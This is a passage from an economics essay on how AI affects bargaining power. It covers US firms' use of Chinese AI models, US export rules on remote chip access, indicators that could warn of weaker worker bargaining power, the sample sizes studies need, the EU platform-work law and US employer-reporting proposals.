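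This is reasonable evidence that many American firms have a better outside option than before, but it does not show that any American supplier has lowered its price in response. The chairmen were concerned with national security and examined only three companies in detail: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

It is hard to tell from usage figures how much these companies depend on Chinese models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that DoorDash had made "non-trivial" use of 25 families of Chinese models, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing costs. All 25 together could have cost as little as $125,000. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most other uses almost immediately. That would mean low switching costs,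 although a company under investigation for using Chinese models has a reason to make them sound easy to replace.

In ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026), a technology executive compares paying a few cents for a million tokens (pieces of words) of a Chinese model's output with paying $30 to $50 for an American model's. Accounts like this show why people switch, but download figures leave out the customers who matter most for measuring bargaining power, those who use the Chinese model to get a discount from an American supplier and stay with that supplier.

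A discount alone would not prove that Chinese competition caused it. According to Quartz (2026), DoorDash's researchers found that Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's Fable 5 both performed better and cost less than the Anthropic models they had used before. Anthropic may have offered better performance at a lower price because of competition from Chinese or American rivals, or because its own costs had fallen.

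One of the chairmen's proposals is to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). If Congress agreed, researchers could compare the discounts that federal contractors and similar firms without federal contracts get from American suppliers before and after the ban. If the contractors' discounts shrank relative to the other firms', the Chinese alternative had probably been giving them leverage. If nothing changed, it might only mean that contractors had already been avoiding Chinese models.

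The chairmen also warn of dependence in the other direction. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread adoption gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage. Because a company can keep running a model it has already downloaded, that leverage would come mainly from licence terms and access to later versions. Its size depends on how quickly an old model becomes inadequate and what the best non-Chinese replacement costs. According to Bot Mutiny, Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer, so neither had yet faced a price rise from one.

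### American limits on rented chips

Governments can also gain power by restricting access to technology. American export controls limit China's purchases of advanced chips, and the House Select Committee on China argued in April 2026 that China's weakness in chipmaking had left it dependent on foreign cloud computing. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets that dependence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China.

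The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold, whether they are in one data centre or several linked ones.

The cost to a Chinese laboratory is the difference between its current price and the price of the best legal substitute. If it rents 5,000 chips at $2 an hour each and can replace their output for $3, it loses about $44 million a year. If no substitute is available, it loses whatever it could have done with the computing, such as training a better model sooner. A researcher would need to know how many chips Chinese laboratories were renting above the threshold, and whether they could use Chinese chips or divide the work among small, unlinked data centres.

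BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, announced the rule without estimating how much computing it would affect. It is also too early to observe much, because data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. A slower pace of Chinese releases before then would be weak evidence of an effect, and even a later slowdown could have other causes.

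A side that can impose a cost gains bargaining power when it can get something in return for removing that cost or not imposing it. BIS presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing controls, and does not offer to lift it in return for anything. To show that the United States had gained bargaining power over China, researchers would need evidence from negotiations, such as a Chinese concession that followed an offer to relax the rule. They would also have to count the business that American chipmakers and foreign data centres lose, because a government under pressure from its own companies may not be able to keep a restriction in place.

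The rule is meant to weaken Chinese laboratories, but it could also strengthen American AI suppliers against their American customers. If it slows Chinese laboratories, American firms will have a worse alternative to American models. In the insurer's case, a fallback that drops from $7.6 million back to $7 million raises the price of the American model from $1.35 million to $1.5 million.

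## Which measures could warn policymakers in time

If AI weakens workers' bargaining power, governments could raise minimum pay, strengthen workers' legal rights or make it easier to change jobs. New laws and programmes take time to work, so officials would want to know about the loss early. But the earliest figures are also the easiest to misread, and careful estimates from company accounts may describe the labour market as it was several years earlier.

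The table compares the main measures. The delays are approximate and differ between countries.

| Measure | Delay before data arrive | Coverage | Separates outside options from bargaining weight? | Likeliest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in job advertisements | Days to weeks | Jobs advertised with a wage | No | Employers advertise a different mix of jobs |
| Moves between employers | Weeks from online profiles, up to a year or more from official records | People with profiles, or most employees | Partly, since moves mainly follow outside options | An ordinary hiring slump |
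| Pay workers expect elsewhere | Weeks | People in the survey | Yes, for outside options as workers see them | Frightening news about AI |
| Business spending on freelancers and AI | About three months | One payment company's customers | No | Firms finish projects or hire freelancers another way |
| Platform pay per trip | Days for the platform, months for outsiders | One platform's workers | No, without data on costs and rival jobs | An influx of new drivers |
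| Pay in union contracts | None, as contracts set future pay | Workers with a current contract | No | One-off payments end |
| Average wages and employment | One month to over a year | Most employees | No | The mix of workers changes |
| Labour share | One to two months, then revisions | Whole economy | No | Firms with few workers produce more of the output |
| Markdowns and rent sharing | Two years or more | Firms with detailed accounts | Only with strong assumptions | Firms buy labour-saving equipment |

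None of these measures isolates the bargaining weight, because statistical agencies rarely record pay, outside options and the value of the work for the same people.

Union contracts are the only forward-looking source in the table. The European Central Bank (ECB) uses them for its wage tracker. According to Debrecen Sun's *ECB Wage Tracker Signals Lower and More Stable Wage Pressures* (2025), the bank used contracts from eight euro-area countries, with data up to early October 2025, to project pay until September 2026. For the last three months, the contracts covered only 19.4 per cent of employees and implied annual pay growth of 2.2 per cent. The estimate rose to 2.6 per cent in a later release reported by Il Sole 24 Ore.

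The later release also put growth in the first quarter of 2026 at just 1.8 per cent, mainly because many workers had received one-off payments in 2024 but not in 2025. Suppose a worker earns €36,000 plus a one-off payment of €1,000, and the next year gets a 4 per cent raise to €37,440 but no extra payment. Her total pay rises by 1.2 per cent. An official who saw only the total could mistake the end of a one-off payment for a loss of bargaining power.

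### Why job offers and job moves should change first

An employer can lower its next job offer as soon as it thinks AI has made the job easier to fill, well before it would risk cutting the pay of current staff. Suppose a tenth of the workers in some exposed occupations start a new job each year, and starting pay falls by 10 per cent. After a year, average pay in those occupations is only about 1 per cent lower. If they account for a tenth of all pay, total national pay falls by 0.1 per cent. The American labour share, recently 52.8 per cent, would then drop by about 0.05 percentage points, too little to distinguish from an ordinary data revision.

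Job moves should also react quickly, because people can't move to jobs that rival firms have stopped offering. Wages may react later, because employers may take longer to notice that fewer people are resigning and may not give smaller raises until the next annual review. Employment can stay level if firms hire fewer people but also lose fewer.

This order can fail. A platform that sets pay by software can cut it overnight for everyone already working there. Freelancers may lose work before their rates fall, because clients can stop hiring them. An employer can mention AI in pay talks with current staff while still advertising the old starting rate. Where a minimum wage or union scale fixes that rate, the employer may ask for more experience or a faster pace instead of cutting it. Advertised pay can rise if firms stop advertising junior jobs, and job moves can rise if people leave a threatened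 occupation.

The American results of Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín only partly fit the expected order. Job moves fell early, but the gap in median pay peaked before most of the fall in starting pay. An official who waited for advertised pay to fall first could therefore have missed the change.

### How many workers a study needs

Early effects are likely to be small, and small effects need large samples. Suppose a researcher wants to detect a 2 per cent pay gap between workers at firms with and without a certain AI system. Even after accounting for things like occupation and experience, pay varies between individuals with a standard deviation of about 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, or very roughly 30 per cent. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a gap where there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. These two choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84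 in the formula:

workers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 3,500

The formula treats every worker as a separate piece of evidence, but colleagues share an employer's pay policy. If the study includes 50 workers from each firm, and the correlation between colleagues' unexplained pay is 0.05, the sample has to grow by this factor:

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

The researcher then needs about 12,200 workers in each group, from 244 firms.

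Studying bigger firms hardly helps, because with the same correlation, 10,000 workers at one firm provide about as much information as 20 workers who each work at a different firm. Average pay at two firms could easily differ by 9 or 10 per cent for reasons unrelated to AI, so comparing one firm that uses AI with one that does not cannot reveal a 2 per cent effect. Giving the system to randomly chosen workers within one firm avoids this problem, but cannot detect a loss shared by all the firm's workers, including those who were not given the system.

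Small countries may have too few firms for a study to detect small effects on pay. With only 40 suitable firms that have the system and 40 that don't, again with 50 workers each, researchers can reliably detect only effects of about 5 per cent or more. They could then find "no significant effect" even if pay had fallen by 3 or 4 per cent.

Following the same people over time requires fewer workers, because pay changes vary less than pay levels. If the standard deviation of the changes is 0.1, about 390 workers per group are enough, or 1,350 after allowing for the same correlation between colleagues. But many firms give everyone a similar raise, so this correlation could be much higher for changes than for levels, and the researcher would then need more firms.

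### Philip Lane's warning about European workers

The ECB's chief economist, Philip Lane, said in Dublin on 13 October 2026 that AI's potential to replace some workers "could" weaken their bargaining power, slow wage growth and reduce labour's share of income. The ECB published the speech as *The AI opportunity for Europe* (2026). Reuters reported it more strongly, as a warning that AI was limiting European workers' bargaining power. WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026), which describes the Reuters report, includes Lane's more cautious claim.

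Lane's evidence was that inflation was running at twice the ECB's 2 per cent target, yet wages had not risen to make up for it. He added that AI had not yet changed labour market trends, but that low hiring gave workers fewer opportunities to demand higher pay. This is reasonable evidence that workers were in a weak position, but it does not show that AI was the cause.

Wages could also have lagged behind prices because many union contracts dated from 2025, when inflation was close to 2 per cent. Hiring could have been low because credit was expensive. Lane said that companies around the world were borrowing so much to build AI capacity that they were raising everyone's borrowing costs. If this made European firms hire less, AI could have worsened workers' outside options even at firms that did not use it.

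Other ECB research (2026) compared American occupations and found that the risk of replacement by AI had made no significant difference to the growth of median hourly wages since 2019. Allwork.Space's *AI has not yet hurt overall U.S. employment or wages* (2026) reports that employment fell by more than 4 per cent between 2019 and 2025 in high-risk jobs, such as economist or graphic designer, and rose by 13 per cent in low-risk ones, such as electrician. If AI caused these changes, it affected employment before median wages, but the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic.

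A 2025 European Central Bank (ECB) survey of 3,500 firms found no significant difference in job creation and destruction between firms that used AI and firms that did not, according to The Brussels Times' *AI not replacing EU workers on a massive scale yet, says ECB*. In February 2026, the bank's president, Christine Lagarde, told the European Parliament that AI was raising productivity but had not caused a wave of layoffs, as Reuters' *ECB sees no wave of AI-led layoffs yet, Lagarde says* (2026) reports. These findings are somewhat reassuring about jobs, but less so about pay at firms where AI is so far only a threat.

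### What fast spending data can show

Payment companies can see what businesses buy long before official surveys report it. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used card and invoice records from Ramp, an American expense management company where Stevens works, to test whether firms were replacing freelancers with AI. It came out in January 2026 with data up to September 2025.

Stevens studied firms that paid for work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022. He divided the firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to these marketplaces, then compared them using a difference-in-differences design. By the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of spending had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the most dependent group than in the least dependent one, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic had risen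 by 0.8 points more.

Stevens estimates that the most dependent firms spent 3 cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance spending. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about 5 cents. The estimate for the next group is 30 cents, and Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between 3 and 30 cents.

The design has a serious weakness, because it sorts firms by their freelance spending and then measures the later fall in that spending. A firm that hired freelancers to build a website in spring 2022 would be in the most dependent group, and its freelance spending would drop once the website was finished, with or without AI. Stevens notes that this group had spent significantly more on freelancers in late 2021 than in the first half of 2022, so the decline may have begun before ChatGPT existed. He argues that the later drop was much larger and lasted, but spending would also stay lower if firms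 had finished unusually large projects.

The data leave out firms that had not been using these marketplaces, freelancers whom firms hired directly, AI from companies such as Google and Microsoft, and the cost of engineers who get the AI to work. Stevens does not claim that total demand for labour fell.

Even a correct estimate of lost spending would not measure bargaining power, because spending depends on both hourly rates and hours worked. If a firm cuts its spending on freelancers from $1,000 to $600, it may be buying the same 20 hours at $30 instead of $50, or only 12 hours at $50. Researchers could distinguish the two if marketplaces published hourly rates and hours for the same freelancers over time. Without those figures, a sudden fall in spending is mainly useful for deciding which occupations to investigate.

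### Records that would make warnings more reliable

Many surveys ask firms whether they use AI, but a yearly yes-or-no answer can't distinguish a firm that started in January from one that started in December. A dated record would give the day a system went live, which workers it affected, what it did and whether a manager could overrule it. A statistical agency could link these records to monthly payroll data and check whether pay changed before or after the system arrived.

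Davis argues that such data should cover AI that manages people as well as AI that does their tasks, and that researchers should be able to link the data to tax records. He would add the questions to the US Annual Business Survey, which collects data from 300,000 businesses a year. The idea is practical, since the EU and Israel have already asked firms about AI in human resources.

Employers could also agree to introduce a system in stages. A company with 60 call centres might draw lots to decide which 20 get it in January, which in May and which in September. Until September, the centres without the system would serve as a comparison for those with it. The company loses little, since it could rarely equip all of them at once. But staff at the last centres would know the system was coming, and might already accept smaller raises. Researchers should therefore ask all staff what they expect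 before anyone announces the plan, and again before each stage. The sample-size calculation applies here too, and even 60 centres may be too few to detect a small effect on pay.

For platform work, the useful data cover every offer, including those the worker refused, and record the customer's payment, the worker's pay and the time spent waiting. Waiting time matters because it accounted for most of the fall in hourly pay in the audit of British Uber drivers.

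The survey of workers' pay expectations suggested earlier would give faster warnings if it were repeated every three months instead of every year. It could also include questions about how long people think it would take to find another job and what offers they have received. If expectations fell but offers did not, giving workers accurate information about pay might solve much of the problem. If both fell, workers would probably need more employers to choose from, or legal protection. Adding these questions would cost little, and the answers would arrive within weeks.

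### What Europe's platform law adds

The EU's Platform Work Directive could make some of these records available. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the directive presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026).

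The directive also regulates algorithmic management by giving workers the right to be informed about automated systems, have a human review significant decisions, and contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Platforms must declare work in the country where people do it, which should help governments count platform workers.

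Governments adopted the directive in October 2024 and had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all the others missed it. The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli found that about half of the countries that had not adopted laws were debating them, and that France was still drafting its own. Late countries risk fines, and unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing protections.

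The directive also requires platforms to give national authorities figures such as the number of workers, their average hours and their average income. These averages would improve on what most governments have now, but they can hide a widening gap between drivers, and they understate waiting time if a platform counts only paid hours. Authorities would learn much more about bargaining power if they also asked for a random sample of individual trips.

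If the remaining countries pass their laws at different times, researchers can use the delay to compare platform pay in countries where the law has taken effect with pay in countries still waiting for it. They would need to start collecting pay data in the late countries now, before the rules change there. Four countries are a small sample, though, and governments chose when to act. A platform might also change its app across Europe at once, which would hide the law's effect.

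### American proposals to make employers report

The main federal proposal in the United States, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained, and how many positions they had left unfilled, because of AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the bill in November 2025. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

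Counting unfilled positions would reveal firms that shrink without layoffs. But the bill would not collect wage data, so it would miss a firm that used the threat of AI to hold down pay while keeping all its staff.

The larger problem is that employers would have to say what caused each change. A company that lost a big customer and bought an AI system in the same month may not know why it needs fewer people. It may also have a reason to prefer one answer, since blaming AI can make it look modern to investors and denying AI's role can avoid bad publicity. In 2025 New York State added a box to its layoff notices for employers to tick if automation was a cause, and in the first months no employer ticked it. That could mean AI had caused no large layoffs there, or that employers didn't want to admit it had.

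Asking employers for facts would work better than asking them for causes. An employer can accurately report that it started using a system on 3 March and that 340 people work with it. Researchers can then estimate the system's effect by comparing many firms. Employers might still disagree about which software counts as AI, so they should report what the software does, for example whether it writes text, sets shifts or ranks staff.

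Businesses can reasonably object to the cost of reporting and to telling rivals which systems they use. Most already send payroll figures to the tax authorities, so the extra work would mainly be describing each system and giving its start date. Governments could exempt the smallest firms and publish only industry totals, after a delay. A sample survey of small firms could fill much of the gap in the data left by the exemption.

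Privacy is harder to protect. A job title, a workplace and a month can be enough to identify someone, and trip records can reveal where a driver lives. Statistical agencies usually remove names, limit access to approved researchers on secure computers, and withhold figures for very small groups. Denmark links pay records to survey answers, as in the study of chatbot users, so the approach is workable. Workers' answers about their outside options need extra protection, because an employer who saw that someone expected to earn less elsewhere could use this in the next pay negotiation.

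### Acting early or waiting for proof

Suppose officials monitor 100 occupations, and AI has weakened workers' bargaining position in ten of them. With the usual 80 per cent power and 5 per cent significance level, a quarterly test would on average detect eight of the ten and raise 4.5 false alarms among the other 90, so only about 64 per cent of the alarms would be genuine.

Whether officials should act on one of these alarms depends on what the response costs:

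probability needed to justify acting = cost of the response ÷ loss it would prevent

If spending $10 million on pay information and legal advice would prevent a loss of $50 million, it makes sense whenever the chance of a real loss is above 20 per cent. A wage-support programme that costs $80 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million makes sense only when that chance is above 80 per cent. If the chance is 64 per cent, officials should fund the information and advice but wait before starting the wage-support programme.

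Officials could also require a second alarm in the following quarter. If errors in the two quarters were unrelated, this would cut false alarms from 4.5 to about 0.2 but detect only six of the ten real cases. Workers would also lose pay for another three months. In practice, one hiring slump could cause false alarms in both quarters. A second alarm from a different source, such as workers' reports of the offers they have received, would be more convincing than the same measure twice.

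A central bank could misjudge AI's effect on bargaining power in either direction. If the ECB concluded that AI had permanently weakened workers, it would expect wages to put less pressure on prices and might set interest rates lower. But if wages were lagging only because old contracts had not yet expired, they would catch up and inflation could last longer. If the bank instead ignored a real loss of bargaining power, it might keep rates too high and reduce hiring further, leaving workers with even fewer alternatives.

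Lane (2026), in *AI and monetary policy*, recommends basing interest-rate decisions on incoming data because AI's effects are so uncertain. Lane also warns that AI could intensify job losses in a recession, since it gives firms a substitute for labour. If so, waiting for data would do the most harm in a recession, when a hiring slump also makes the early measures hardest to interpret. Officials can prepare by starting the surveys and linking the payroll records before a recession, because workers cannot be relied on to remember accurately what offers they had a year ago.
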